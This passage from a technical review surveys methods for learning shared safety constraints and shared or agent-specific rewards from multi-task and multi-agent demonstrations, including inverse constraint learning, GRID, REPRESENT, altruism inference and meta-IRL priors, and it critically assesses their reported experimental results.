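Generating all the better-scoring routes becomes impractical for a robot whose state has 30 numbers and whose task lasts 1,000 steps. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) replaces this search with a game and calls the problem *inverse constraint learning*, by analogy with IRL. Its motivating example is a friend who makes toast or washes the dishes in someone else's kitchen and would not break a plate during either job.

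The game has two players, both of them parts of the learning program, and repeats two steps:

1. For each task k, the policy player finds the policy π_k that earns the most of the known task reward while obeying the current constraint.
2. The constraint player compares these policies with the experts' policies and chooses the constraint c that makes Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)] as large as possible.

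Here J(π, c) is the total penalty that a policy π receives under c, and πₖᴱ is the expert's policy for task k. Roughly, if the program starts with no constraint, the policy player takes every short cut that increases its reward. The constraint player then penalises the short cuts that the experts did not take, and the policy player has to find another way to earn reward. The constraint player also considers the policies from earlier rounds, so that old short cuts remain forbidden.

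For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, at least one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns as much as the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly more often. That constraint may not be the true one, because two constraints may differ only in states that the expert never visits, and then the demonstrations provide no basis for choosing between them.

With one task, the game tends to produce a far too broad constraint. Learning programs usually add some randomness to their policies, so the policy player occasionally visits every state it can reach. The constraint player then gets the best score by forbidding every state the expert did not visit. A robot that had only seen someone make toast would treat the sink as forbidden. If the robot also sees someone wash the dishes, forbidding the sink penalises that expert too, which lowers the constraint player's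 score. Breaking plates stays forbidden because neither expert does it.

Kim and colleagues give two answers to how many tasks are enough. To determine the constraint exactly, the observer needs as many sufficiently different expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, and the constraint must limit each expert's reward. An 8 × 8 grid with four moves has 256 such pairs. They consider this too demanding, so they instead require the learned constraint to work well only on average for new tasks from the same source. The number of tasks this requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. Halving ε quadruples the number of tasks, and squaring the number of candidates about doubles it.

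Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot. In the first experiments, the robot's only task was to run forwards while obeying either a speed limit or a boundary line. They gave the program the form of the constraint, a linear function of speed or position, so it had to find only the parameters. One task was enough under these conditions: after ten rounds, the error was 0.006 for the speed limit and below 0.001 for the line. A version of Chou and colleagues' 2018 method had errors of 0.246 and 0.311, although Kim and colleagues had to adapt it to search over policies instead of routes.

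The main experiment removed that knowledge. The robot had to cross a maze to one of ten goals, and could walk through the walls but paid a penalty for each step inside one. The program saw experts reach all ten goals but never entered the true maze itself. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of using the demonstrations:

- A network that learned from one goal added false walls, which would have blocked the routes to more than half of the goals.
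- Ten networks that each learned from one goal also failed, whether the researchers averaged their outputs or took the maximum.
- One network that learned from all ten goals together recovered most of the maze.

In the second result, the ten networks had together been trained on every demonstration, but each had marked as walls the places its own expert did not visit, and combining the maps did not remove those walls. The observer therefore has to look for one constraint that fits all the tasks at once. With the joint network, the robot matched the experts' rewards and violations across the ten goals, but the network had been trained on those same goals.

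In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) return to comparing a demonstration with better alternatives. Their program learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to try small changes to the expert's actions over a few steps. It scores each version by adding the known reward for those steps to an estimate of the reward still to come. The estimate is needed because a change may increase the reward over those steps only by postponing a loss. If the changed version scores higher than the original, the program treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour. They prove that this conclusion is correct if the expert is optimal and the model and estimates are exact.

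In four mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions averaged 71% of their combined area. The main earlier method reached 43%, even though it also had recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. In five robot simulations, the new method had 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier one. These are strong results for an observer that sees only safe demonstrations, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether pooling different tasks improves the constraint.

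### Danger depends on the body

A careful driver avoids hitting trees and also avoids being five metres from one at high speed. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the set of all states from which the agent can no longer avoid failure, which is larger than the set of failures itself. A driver who never hits a tree never enters either set, so the demonstrations cannot distinguish the two, and adding tasks does not help if all the drivers have the same car.

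Qadri and colleagues ran Kim and colleagues' method on about 200 navigation tasks around a round obstacle, once with an agile vehicle and once with a clumsy one. The method learned a larger region to avoid for the clumsy vehicle, although the obstacle was the same. They compare this to learning a value function when one wanted a reward function, because the result depends on how the agent moves as well as on what it must avoid.

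The difference matters when an observer applies a learned constraint to an agent with another body. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes transferring constraints from a simulated four-legged robot to one with two disabled legs and to a simple point-shaped robot. According to Qadri and colleagues, a constraint transfers well if the demonstrator was agile enough to stop or turn at the last moment. Otherwise, a more agile agent that obeys the constraint will avoid places where it would have been safe. They suggest learning a constraint from each of several bodies and keeping only the states that they all forbid. Using different bodies would then help isolate the obstacle, much as using different goals helps isolate the constraint.

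### Learning a shared reward

Glazer and colleagues applied similar reasoning to rewards. Their method, MT-CSIRL, builds on adversarial IRL, which trains two parts together. A policy tries to imitate the expert, and a *discriminator* estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert and not from the policy. For task t, their discriminator is

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′) + r_t(s, a, s′)) / [exp(f(s, a, s′) + r_t(s, a, s′)) + π_t(a | s)]

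where r_t is the known task reward, π_t is the policy for that task and f is the common-sense reward that the program has to learn. Every task has its own policy, but all of them use the same f. Since r_t already explains why the expert closes the drawer, f has to explain only how the expert goes about it.

Each policy then trains on the sum of r_t and f. Because f starts out random, it can disrupt a policy that hasn't yet learned the task. Glazer and colleagues therefore multiply f by the ratio of r_t to its maximum, so that f gains influence as the policy improves.

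The researchers tested the method on Meta-world, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. They gave the experts one of two common-sense rewards in addition to the task reward. The first was highest when the arm's hand moved at a speed of 0.8, and the second when the size of the arm's commands was 3. Neither depended on the task. Because the researchers chose these rewards and built them into every expert, the experiments test whether a program can find a shared reward that is known to exist, but provide no evidence about which rewards real agents share.

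The experiments had three stages, each with more varied demonstrations than the last. In the table, 100% means that a newly trained agent reached the target speed or command size:

| Demonstrations | Test | Speed | Command size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one target | Same task and target | Habit not learned | Habit not learned |
| One task, five targets | New targets, same task | 82–93% | 90–92% |
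| One task, five targets | Other tasks | 20–50% | 43–63% |
| Six tasks, five targets each | An unseen task | 86% | 92% |

A "target" is a position, such as where the drawer is. In the first stage, the policy that trained alongside the discriminator learned the habit. But when Glazer and colleagues trained a new agent from scratch on the finished reward, it did not learn the habit, even for the same drawer in the same place. The learned speed reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. Successful imitation is therefore poor evidence that a program has found the reward. The new agent probably failed because f only has to correct the mistakes of the current policy, and a new agent makes different ones.

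Varying the target produced a reward that worked for new targets but transferred poorly to other tasks. On the unseen task in the final stage, an agent with no common-sense reward reached about 40% of the target speed and 52% of the target command size. Most second-stage results on other tasks were near or below these figures, so the learned reward probably added little there.

Demonstrations from several tasks produced a reward that did transfer. Its correlation with the true reward on the unseen task was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for command size. The new agents came much closer to the expert than the alternatives did, and almost always completed the task:

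| Agent on the unseen task | Speed | Success | Command size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Whole reward learned for each task | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |
| Task reward plus learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |

The learned reward closed about three quarters of the gap between the task-only agent and the expert in speed, and about 86% of the gap in command size. The agent in the third row learned its whole reward from demonstrations, without a known task reward. It did worst, even though it also had demonstrations from the test task. Knowing S_i therefore seems to have helped a lot in finding G.

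The quantity of data does not explain the improvement from the first stage to the second, since the researchers used 60,000 recordings of one target in the first and 50,000, spread over five targets, in the second. The kind of variety also matters. Ten goals were enough for Kim and colleagues because the walls stayed in place and the experts' routes covered the maze. Five drawer positions gave no information about how an expert presses a button. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a related point about agents with different rewards in the same environment. If the rewards share enough structure, an observer that pools the data does not need every agent to visit every state, as long as other agents visit the states that one agent misses.

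### Bans, budgets and penalties

Constraints and common-sense rewards describe different kinds of caution, and the same behaviour can be evidence for one and against the other. Suppose a household robot watches a person who can climb the stairs or take a lift that uses 3 units of electricity. The robot knows how many points the time saved by the lift is worth on each errand. The person climbs the stairs on one errand, where the lift would gain 1 point, and takes the lift on another, where it would gain 2.

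If the person loses p points for each unit of electricity, the first choice shows that 3p is at least 1 and the second that 3p is at most 2. The robot can conclude that p lies between 0.33 and 0.67. A robot that considered only bans would learn from the second errand that the lift is allowed, but it could not explain the choice on the first. Glazer and colleagues prefer soft rewards to bans because of cases like this.

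However, a penalty cannot replace every constraint. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, 2023) study limits on a total, such as how often an agent may visit a cell. They prove that a single shared penalty may fail to explain two tasks even if the observer knows both task rewards.

Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between a fast road and a slow one, and may take the fast road at most half the time. The fast road is worth 2 points more than the slow one on an ordinary day and 10 points more on an urgent day. On both days, the best permitted policy is to take the fast road half the time. A penalty on the fast road can produce this mixture only if it makes the two roads equally good, which requires a penalty of 2 on the ordinary day and 10 on the urgent one. No single penalty works for both days. Kim and colleagues avoid this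 problem by giving the shared constraint a different weight in each task.

Lindner and colleagues also tested shared penalties on 10 × 10 grids with limits of this kind. One IRL method estimated a separate reward for each demonstration (S_i) and a penalty common to all of them (G). Another received the true task rewards and estimated only the penalty. Neither learned to stay within the limits. The test was hard for these methods because their form of reward may be unable to represent such limits.

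In a driving simulator, agents with IRL rewards usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with their goal. They broke the rules much more often when given a new goal. Lindner and colleagues think this happened because the penalty was no longer the right size relative to the new reward. An observer that applies a learned G to a new agent faces the same risk.

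Their own method treats any mixture of the demonstrated behaviours as safe instead of using penalties, and does not need to know the demonstrators' rewards. It stayed safe in all of these tests, but needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to mixing old behaviours may perform very badly on a new task.

### When the observer does not know the tasks

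The methods of Chou, Kim and Glazer and their colleagues all depend on correct task rewards. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, point out that if an expert departs from the assumed task for a reason other than safety, the program treats the safe states the expert passed up as part of the constraint. If an agent makes a detour because it likes blue tiles, an observer that believes the agent wants only the pellet will conclude that the direct route is dangerous. This is the reverse of the earlier mistake about the blue tile, because the observer now mistakes a private taste for a shared harm.

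Mistakes of this kind should partly cancel out across agents if their private tastes differ, since some will use the route that others avoid. They will remain if most agents share a motive that the observer left out of the task rewards.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to infer the constraint and the preferences together. Their program receives a mix of unlabelled demonstrations and repeats three steps. It estimates which type of expert produced each demonstration, updates each type's preferences, and then looks for cells forbidden to everyone. It considers only cells that no expert visited, and adds one to the constraint if this makes the demonstrations sufficiently more likely under the current preferences.

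The test used a 6 × 6 grid and 20 demonstrations, ten from experts who liked grass and ten from experts who liked rocks. Water was forbidden to both groups. The program separated the two preferences and correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless cells that nobody had visited, because two types of expert did not provide enough variety to rule them out. All the experts started in the same corner and walked to the same goal, so the program only had to infer which terrain they liked, not where they were going.

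## Simulations and robot studies that split the rewards of agents with different goals

Shah and colleagues' program had to find a ban that everyone obeyed and the preferences of each type of expert at the same time. Other programs try to estimate the rewards G and every S_i together for agents whose goals differ. Chang and colleagues give their program each agent's total reward, while roboticists at the Georgia Institute of Technology start from demonstrations sorted by style. Villin and Dimitrakakis study groups of agents that may also care about one another. The programs also use different rules to choose among the many splits that fit the data.

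### Two networks that add up to one reward

Chang and colleagues call their method GRID, short for General Reward Inference and Disentanglement. Its data record which agent acted, the state, the action and the reward that the agent received. One neural network takes the state and the action and outputs G. Another takes the same inputs plus ωᵢ, one or two numbers that represent agent i, and outputs S_i. Training adjusts both networks and the numbers ωᵢ to keep three quantities low:

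- The *reconstruction loss* is the squared difference between G + S_i and the reward that the agent actually received.
- The *embedding loss* is the squared error of a third network, which tries to work out ωᵢ from the state, the action and the predicted reward. It can succeed only if the predicted rewards differ between agents, so this loss ties S_i to the individual.
- The *emphasis loss* is −exp(G) / (exp(G) + exp(S_i)), which falls as G rises relative to S_i.

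The network for S_i receives everything that the network for G receives, so it could learn each agent's whole reward and leave G at zero. Chang and colleagues therefore make the S_i network much smaller. In their simplest experiment it has 4 units per layer, against 1,024 in the network for G, and in the others it has 64. A small network can represent only simple functions, so the network for G has to learn anything complicated that the agents have in common.

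The emphasis loss is supposed to make G account for most of the total, but its formula depends on whether G is higher than S_i, not on whether it is larger in magnitude. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for touching lava. The fraction in the formula is about 0.00005 if G contains the whole penalty and 0.99995 if S_i does, so the loss is lower when the penalty is wrongly placed in S_i.

The networks can get around the emphasis loss by adding a constant to G everywhere and subtracting it from every S_i. With a constant of 10, the fraction for lava is close to 1 even when G contains the whole penalty. This may be why the learned G can have an offset, which Chang and colleagues remove by rescaling. When the offset is large, the emphasis loss should barely differ between splits, so the split should depend mostly on the size limit.

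### What GRID recovered

The simplest test used three artificial agents with rewards cos x + x, cos x and cos x − x. GRID received 2,000 samples with x between −4π and 4π. Its shared reward, G, was a cosine wave with an offset, and its agent-specific rewards were the three straight lines.

The researchers intended this split, but others fit just as well. G could be cos x + x, with private rewards of 0, −x and −2x, which are no more complicated. The intended private rewards, x, 0 and −x, also average zero, so an observer could have found the cosine by averaging the three totals.

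Chang and colleagues then removed both safeguards, using 1,024 units per layer in both networks and no emphasis loss. G collapsed to zero everywhere, and each S_i became that agent's entire reward. When they restored the emphasis loss but kept the large networks, G recovered some of the wave and the rest ended up in the S_i terms. They conclude that both safeguards are necessary, but they did not test small networks without the emphasis loss, so the size limit might be enough by itself.

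Limiting the size amounts to assuming that private motives are simpler than shared ones. This is true of a straight line and a wave, but it could easily be false of real agents. A shared aversion to lava is simple, while a private goal such as cooking a particular recipe involves many ingredients and steps. If the network is too small to represent the whole recipe, training might put the unexplained part into G.

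In the 8 × 8 world with lava, wood, stone and diamond, GRID had to split rewards that depend on a map. The learned G marked the lava as bad, and each agent's S_i marked the squares from which it could collect its own material. Chang and colleagues saw no overlap between the maps, but they judged this by eye and did not measure the error.

The data for this test came from agents at four stages of training, with 500 recordings from each stage. Beginners often walk into lava, so the recordings should include the penalty many times. An observer that watched only skilled agents would rarely see it. Chang and colleagues say that GRID may fail to separate shared rewards from agent-specific ones unless the data cover both the situations that matter to everyone and those that matter to one agent. This condition is hard to meet when observing competent people, because they seldom show what happens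 when they ignore a danger.

### Training new drivers on the shared part

The largest GRID experiment used a driving simulator with four lanes, numbered 0 to 3. All three demonstrators earned up to 1 point per step for speed and lost 0.5 for a crash. Each also earned 0.1 for driving in its own favourite lane (Lane 0, 1 or 2). GRID's G rose with speed and fell at collisions, as the shared rewards did.

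Chang and colleagues trained a new driver on G alone and compared it with drivers from two methods that learn from everyone's demonstrations at once. *Behavioural cloning* copies the demonstrators' actions, and adversarial IRL infers a single reward for all of them. The score is the total that a driver earned from the true shared reward, averaged over 50 runs:

| Method | Score | Steps driven | Share of steps in Lane 1 |
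|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | 34.7 | 37.9 | 29% |
| Behavioural cloning | 29.8 | 31.7 | 36% |
| Adversarial IRL | 28.8 | 30.4 | 38% |

The demonstrators lasted 33.0 steps on average, so the GRID driver was safer than the agents it had learned from. The other two drivers favoured Lane 1, the middle of the three preferred lanes, which suggests that they had blended incompatible preferences.

But the comparison is unequal, because GRID received the demonstrators' rewards and the other methods received only their behaviour. A fairer comparison, which Chang and colleagues did not run, would train a driver on the average of the three rewards. That average contains the whole shared reward and a bonus of only 0.033 for each of the three lanes, so this driver might have done nearly as well as GRID.

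They did test whether the new driver could acquire a goal that none of the demonstrators had. They continued training each driver with a reward for using Lane 3 and a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour, but no reward for speed or safety. They also included a driver that had originally learned to prefer Lane 0, and one that learned from scratch with the full reward for a Lane 3 driver:

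| Starting point | Score on the shared reward | Share of steps in Lane 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GRID | 34.9 | 37% |
| Lane 0 driver | 34.0 | 35% |
| Behavioural cloning | 29.9 | 34% |
| Adversarial IRL | 24.3 | 29% |
| From scratch | 22.1 | 39% |

GRID scored highest overall, but its lead over the Lane 0 driver is within the margin of error. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting with an agent that has learned one consistent way of driving, rather than from splitting the reward. Chang and colleagues report a larger advantage in following the new preference, 28% over behavioural cloning, but their measure also rises when a driver survives longer.

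These experiments also don't test whether an observer can infer an unfamiliar driver's preferences from its driving. The researchers gave each driver a preference for Lane 3 and did not examine whether knowing G would make that preference easier to infer. They name learning both parts directly from demonstrations, without any rewards, as a promising next step.

### One job in several styles

Matthew Gombolay's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology had already worked from demonstrations, in a setting where everyone does the same job but in different styles. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* introduced multi-strategy reward distillation (MSRD) in 2020. It writes the reward behind style i as

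R_i = G + α_i S_i

where G is the reward for the job, S_i is the reward for the style and α_i is a weight that the researchers choose. The program learns all the parts by adversarial IRL, with a penalty on the size of S_i so that G explains as much as possible.

If the totals are fixed and the weights are equal, this squared penalty, the sum of (R_i − G)², is smallest when G is the average of the totals. For three agents that all avoid lava and each collect a different colour of pellet, the average is correctly −10 on lava, but it is ⅓ on every pellet, where the majority rule described earlier would give 0. With 100 agents that each like a different colour, the average on each pellet would be only 0.01, but with two agents G contains half of every difference between them. In practice the program also has to fit the demonstrations, so G need not be exactly the average.

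In simulation, MSRD recovered the task reward better than adversarial IRL that did not split the rewards. The researchers also tested MSRD on a real table tennis task, but nobody knows the demonstrators' true rewards there, so that test can't show whether MSRD split the rewards correctly.

### When the demonstrators are not experts

Most people are not experts, and a method that assumes they are will read their mistakes as preferences. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, address this with a method called REPRESENT, which works in three stages:

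1. For each style, it learns a first estimate of the reward and a policy from the imperfect demonstrations.
2. It adds increasing amounts of random noise to each policy and records what happens. Noise usually makes a policy worse, so the program fits an S-shaped curve that relates the amount of noise to the estimated total reward. The curve smooths out errors in the first estimate.
3. It trains one network for G and one for each S_i, so that their sum over a whole recording matches the curve. It penalises large values of S_i, and a further term pushes the reward for each style to score its own demonstrations differently from those of other styles.

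The noisy recordings show behaviour ranging from mediocre to terrible, so the program can estimate what improvement looks like and extrapolate beyond the demonstrators' level.

Xue and colleagues tested the method on three simulated machines. They produced two styles of demonstration for each by training agents on a mixture of the task reward and a reward for behaving distinctively, and stopping before the agents became skilled. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true task rewards. SSRR is an earlier method that uses noise in the same way but learns one reward without splitting it:

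| Machine | REPRESENT | MSRD | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Double pendulum | 1.00 | −0.30 | −0.27 |

The figures for MSRD and SSRR on the double pendulum varied so much between runs that their sign means little. On Hopper, SSRR reached correlations of 0.93 and 0.92 when it learned from one style at a time, but only 0.58 when it learned from both together. SSRR could not tell the styles apart, so adding data from a second style made its estimate worse.

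These correlations show that REPRESENT learned the shared task, but not that it separated the task from each demonstrator's style. On Hopper, the combined rewards G + S₁ and G + S₂ had correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 with the true task reward, about the same as G alone. The researchers built a reward for distinctive behaviour into the demonstrators but did not compare it with the learned S_i.

The results of training agents on these rewards suggest that the split was imperfect. A Hopper trained on G alone earned 1,692 points from the true task reward, well above the demonstrators' average of 1,393. But a Hopper trained on G + S₂ earned 2,893. If G were the whole task reward, adding a style reward should not improve performance on the task. Some of the task reward may have ended up in S₂, although reinforcement learning can also work better with one reward than another.

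A further experiment used human demonstrations. The experimenters steered a simulated robot arm with a keyboard to move a kettle to a burner, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. The score was the negative distance from the kettle to the burner, added up over time, so scores closer to zero are better:

| Source of behaviour | Pushing the body | Holding the handle |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | −123 | −174 |
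| REPRESENT, G + S_i | −122 | −169 |
| Behavioural cloning | −468 | −529 |

An agent trained on G alone scored −106, better than either style. This would be expected if the styles lowered the score and G did not include them. The agents that kept a style scored only slightly better than the people.

REPRESENT has to know which style each demonstration belongs to. Shah and colleagues' program infers the types itself, but has done so only on a 6 × 6 grid. Xue and colleagues tested at most three styles, all in simulation. Their second stage also requires the learner to try deliberately bad policies, which would be unacceptable in an operating theatre. *DROID* (2023) proposes a method for settings like this, where the learner has only a fixed set of recordings from people with different preferences and strategies.

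### When one agent values another's reward

The methods so far assume that each agent cares only about what happens to itself. Mohamed and colleagues built agents that also cared about others, but the designers chose the form of that concern. Villin and Dimitrakakis ask whether an observer can infer its strength from behaviour. For two agents, their formula becomes

R₁ = r₁ + λ₁ r₂

R₂ = r₂ + λ₂ r₁

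where r_i is what agent i wants for itself and λ_i is its level of altruism. In terms of the split, r_i = G + S_i.

Return to the grid where the first agent likes green pellets, the second likes red ones and lava costs either of them 10 points. If λ₁ is 0.5, the first agent's total reward is:

| Event | First agent's reward |
|---|---|
| It eats a green pellet | 1 |
| It steps in lava | −10 |
| The second agent eats a red pellet | 0.5 |
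| The second agent steps in lava | −5 |

If λ₁ were 0, the two agents would still share the lava penalty, but the first agent would not take a single step to keep the second out of the lava. The −5 in the last row comes from altruism and depends on what lava does to the second agent.

An observer that confuses the two will misjudge both agents. Suppose the first agent can press a button that releases a red pellet next to the second agent. Pressing it takes time, which loses the first agent 0.3 points, but it presses the button because the second agent's meal is worth 0.5 points to it. An observer that has no concept of altruism must conclude that the first agent gets at least 0.3 points from the button or the red pellet. If the observer decides that both agents like red, it will put red into G and wrongly expect the first agent to seek out red pellets when alone.

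In the extreme case where λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, each agent's total reward is r₁ + r₂, so the totals are identical even if the agents' own tastes have nothing in common. A program that looked for the common part of the totals would put everything into G and leave both private parts empty.

Spite causes the opposite error. If λ₁ is −1 and the first agent stands in a corridor to keep the second from reaching its pellet, an observer might infer that the first agent is rewarded for standing in corridors.

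### Why one group is not enough

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that every agent responds to the others by the softmax rule, so no agent could increase the sum of its reward and a bonus for randomness by changing only its own policy. They prove that even if the observer knows every λ_i, they can determine each r_i only up to potential shaping from watching one group, which is the same ambiguity as for a single agent.

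Changing an agent's partners can remove ambiguity about its reward. Partners are part of the agent's surroundings, so changing them changes where its actions lead. For example, walking to a locked door may get the agent into the next room if a helpful partner opens it, but not if the partner is idle. A shaped reward that explains the agent's behaviour with one partner may therefore fail to explain its behaviour with the other. Amin and colleagues obtained similar information by changing a person's task.

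The proof requires the partners to differ enough to satisfy a *rank condition*, which is a test on the tables of probabilities that the agent's actions lead to each next state. Suppose we add a number φ(s) to the value of each state in one group and a possibly different number φ′(s) in the other. The condition holds if these additions change the agent's reward in the same way in both groups only when φ and φ′ are both constant across states. Any other shaping would then be detectable in at least one group.

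Two partners who just stay out of the agent's way do not satisfy this condition, because shaping that depends only on the agent's own position would look the same with either partner. A robot that never interacts with anyone would therefore gain nothing from changing partners, however different they are.

If the condition holds for a selfish agent in two groups, the observer can recover its reward up to a constant. An altruistic agent's reward is harder to recover, because an error about what its partners want can hide an error in r₁. The observer then has to see the partners in two suitable groups as well. This does not take many more agents, and in two-player games three are enough if the observer sees all three pairs.

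The main theorem says that under the same conditions, the observer can also recover every λ_i exactly. Suppose it overestimates how much the first agent cares about others. There are three ways to hide this error, and each fails:

- It could adjust the values of the states, but the rank condition allows only constants, while the effect of altruism varies from state to state.
- It could adjust r₁. But the first agent does different things for a partner who likes red and a partner who likes blue, so the adjustment would have to differ between the groups, and r₁ is the same in both.
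- It could assume that the partners care less about their own goals. But the partners' behaviour in their own groups would contradict this.

The argument depends on the assumption that the partners' rewards vary between states. If they do not, caring about the partners does not change what the agent does, so no observer could detect that it cares.

The theorem also requires ideal conditions, in which the observer knows the exact policies and the temperature, the agents know each other's rewards, and each agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. A parent who cares more about their children than their colleagues would break the last assumption. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that the rank condition is hard to check in practice and recommend a Bayesian method that uses whatever groups are available.

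### Random games and a shared kitchen

Their best method first estimates the agents' policies from the demonstrations, then looks for values of r_i and λ_i under which those policies would be close to softmax responses to one another. This avoids solving the whole game again for every candidate reward.

The first test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. The players were drawn from four agents, which gives four possible groups. The observer received 200 recordings, either all from one group or spread over all four. On a scale where random guessing gives an expected error of 1, the error in inferred altruism was 0.352 with one group and 0.024 with four. The error in the agents' own rewards was about seven times smaller with four groups than with one.

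A more direct method, which solves the game for each candidate, depended much less on having several groups. Its error in estimating altruism was 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four. It had an advantage that it would not have with people, because it assumes that agents play by exactly the rule the researchers used to generate the demonstrations. It was also about 16 times slower with four groups and became less reliable in games with four players.

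In further tests, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that both methods struggled when the observer's prior on the rewards was very narrow or very broad. With an almost flat prior, the estimates of the agents' own rewards were no better than guesses. Behaviour that was nearly random or nearly deterministic was also hard to interpret. Although the theorem describes what could be learned from unlimited data, an observer with limited data still depends on sensible initial assumptions.

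The second experiment was based on the cooking game *Overcooked*. Three simulated chefs, working two at a time, made tomato soup in a small kitchen. One earned reward for delivering soup, one for cooking it and one for both. All three were selfish or slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. The observer saw 1,000 recordings, from either one pair of chefs or all three pairs.

Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an artificial partner that used the inferred rewards and a level of altruism of their choice, from −8 to 8. They measured how far the remaining chef's results differed from what it would have achieved with a partner that knew the true rewards:

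| Observer | Error in the chefs' own rewards | Error in the remaining chef's results |
|---|---|---|
| Their method, three pairs | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Their method, one pair | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL, an existing method, one pair | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With three pairs, the artificial partner behaved almost as intended over the whole range, even though the observer had never seen a kind chef. With MAMQL, increasing the partner's altruism did not help the remaining chef and sometimes harmed it. An altruistic partner can only pursue what it believes the other chef wants, so if that estimate is mixed up with the chefs' spite, a more altruistic partner puts more effort into the wrong goal.

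This experiment is stronger evidence about inferred motives than the earlier tests of considerate behaviour, because the researchers compared the estimates with the true rewards. But the chefs were simulated and behaved as the model assumes. The method also estimates each chef's reward, r_i, separately and does not look for a part that the chefs share, even though cooking and delivering soup both matter to two of them.

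An observer could take that further step by first removing altruism and then splitting each r_i into G and S_i. If the conditions of the theorem hold, each r_i is correct up to a constant, so the observer could compare agents state by state without shaping distorting the comparison.

Knowing G could also help to measure altruism. Suppose the observer knows that every agent loses 10 points for entering lava. It sees the first agent give up 3 points to keep the second out of the lava, but refuse to give up 6. The first agent's λ must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. But if the second agent is fireproof and the first knows it, the first has no reason to help, and the observer would mistake its indifference for selfishness.

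## Tests of whether shared structure makes a new agent easier to read

The coin game with lava proposed earlier would test whether an observer infers a new agent's goal better when it already knows something that agents have in common. Several groups have run similar experiments with simulated agents and, more recently, with people who rate language models' answers.

What the agents share can take two forms. One is the shared reward G, which is the same for every agent. The other is a set of shared *components* that each agent weighs in its own way:

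R_i(s, a) = w_i1 φ₁(s, a) + w_i2 φ₂(s, a) + …

In the grid, φ₁ could be 1 on lava, φ₂ 1 on a green pellet and φ₃ 1 on a red one, with each 0 everywhere else. The first agent's weights are then −10, 1 and 0, and the second agent's are −10, 0 and 1. A fireproof agent that likes green has weights 0, 1 and 0. All three rewards use the same components, but only the first two share a lava penalty.

An observer that knows the components has to estimate three numbers, while one that allows a separate reward for each square of an 8 × 8 grid has to estimate 64. An observer that knows G already knows the lava penalty, but not which other features could matter. An experiment can therefore support one form of sharing without supporting the other.

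### A starting point learned from other tasks

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network that takes an image of the surroundings and outputs rewards. Their program, MandRIL, looks for initial network weights θ that a few demonstrations can easily correct. It repeats three steps on a set of practice tasks:

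1. It starts from θ and adjusts the weights to fit a few demonstrations of one task.
2. It checks how well the adjusted reward predicts further demonstrations of that task.
3. It changes θ so that the adjusted reward would have predicted them better.

The program then starts from θ on each new task. This works roughly like a Gaussian prior centred on θ, because a few small adjustments cannot move the weights far from θ.

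In one experiment, the agent crossed a map to a goal object while avoiding two others, and preferred some kinds of terrain to others. The observer learned from one arrangement of the objects, and the researchers tested the inferred reward on another. With only a few demonstrations, MandRIL's rewards led to much better behaviour than rewards learned from scratch. By 20 demonstrations, the advantage had disappeared, roughly as the earlier weighted-average calculation predicts.

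The other experiment used simulated houses, where the agent had to reach a place or carry an object from one place to another. After 1,004 practice tasks, the observer saw five demonstrations of each new task:

| Starting point | Success at reaching a place | Success at carrying an object |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 87.9% | 42.4% |
| One reward fitted to all the practice tasks | 83.7% | 37.3% |
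| MandRIL | 90.7% | 52.3% |

Xu and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 77.3% for MandRIL, but combining the figures for the two kinds of task gives about 72%. MandRIL also outperformed learning from scratch in houses not used in training, succeeding at 56.3% of the carrying tasks compared with 48.1%.

The middle row shows that a common reward can be a poor prior. The observer adjusted that reward to each new task, as it did with the others, but still did worse than when it started from random weights. MandRIL's own starting point completed only about a fifth of the tasks before adjustment, so it was useful mainly because it was easy to correct. The experiment does not show what the initial weights encoded, which may have been a shared dislike of obstacles or just the ability to recognise a cup.

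### Successor features

*Successor features* make the components explicit. They measure how much of each component an agent can expect after an action, with later amounts discounted in the same way as rewards:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀, a₀) + γ φ(s₁, a₁) + γ² φ(s₂, a₂) + …]

Multiplying each successor feature by the agent's weight for that component and adding up the results gives the Q-value of the action.

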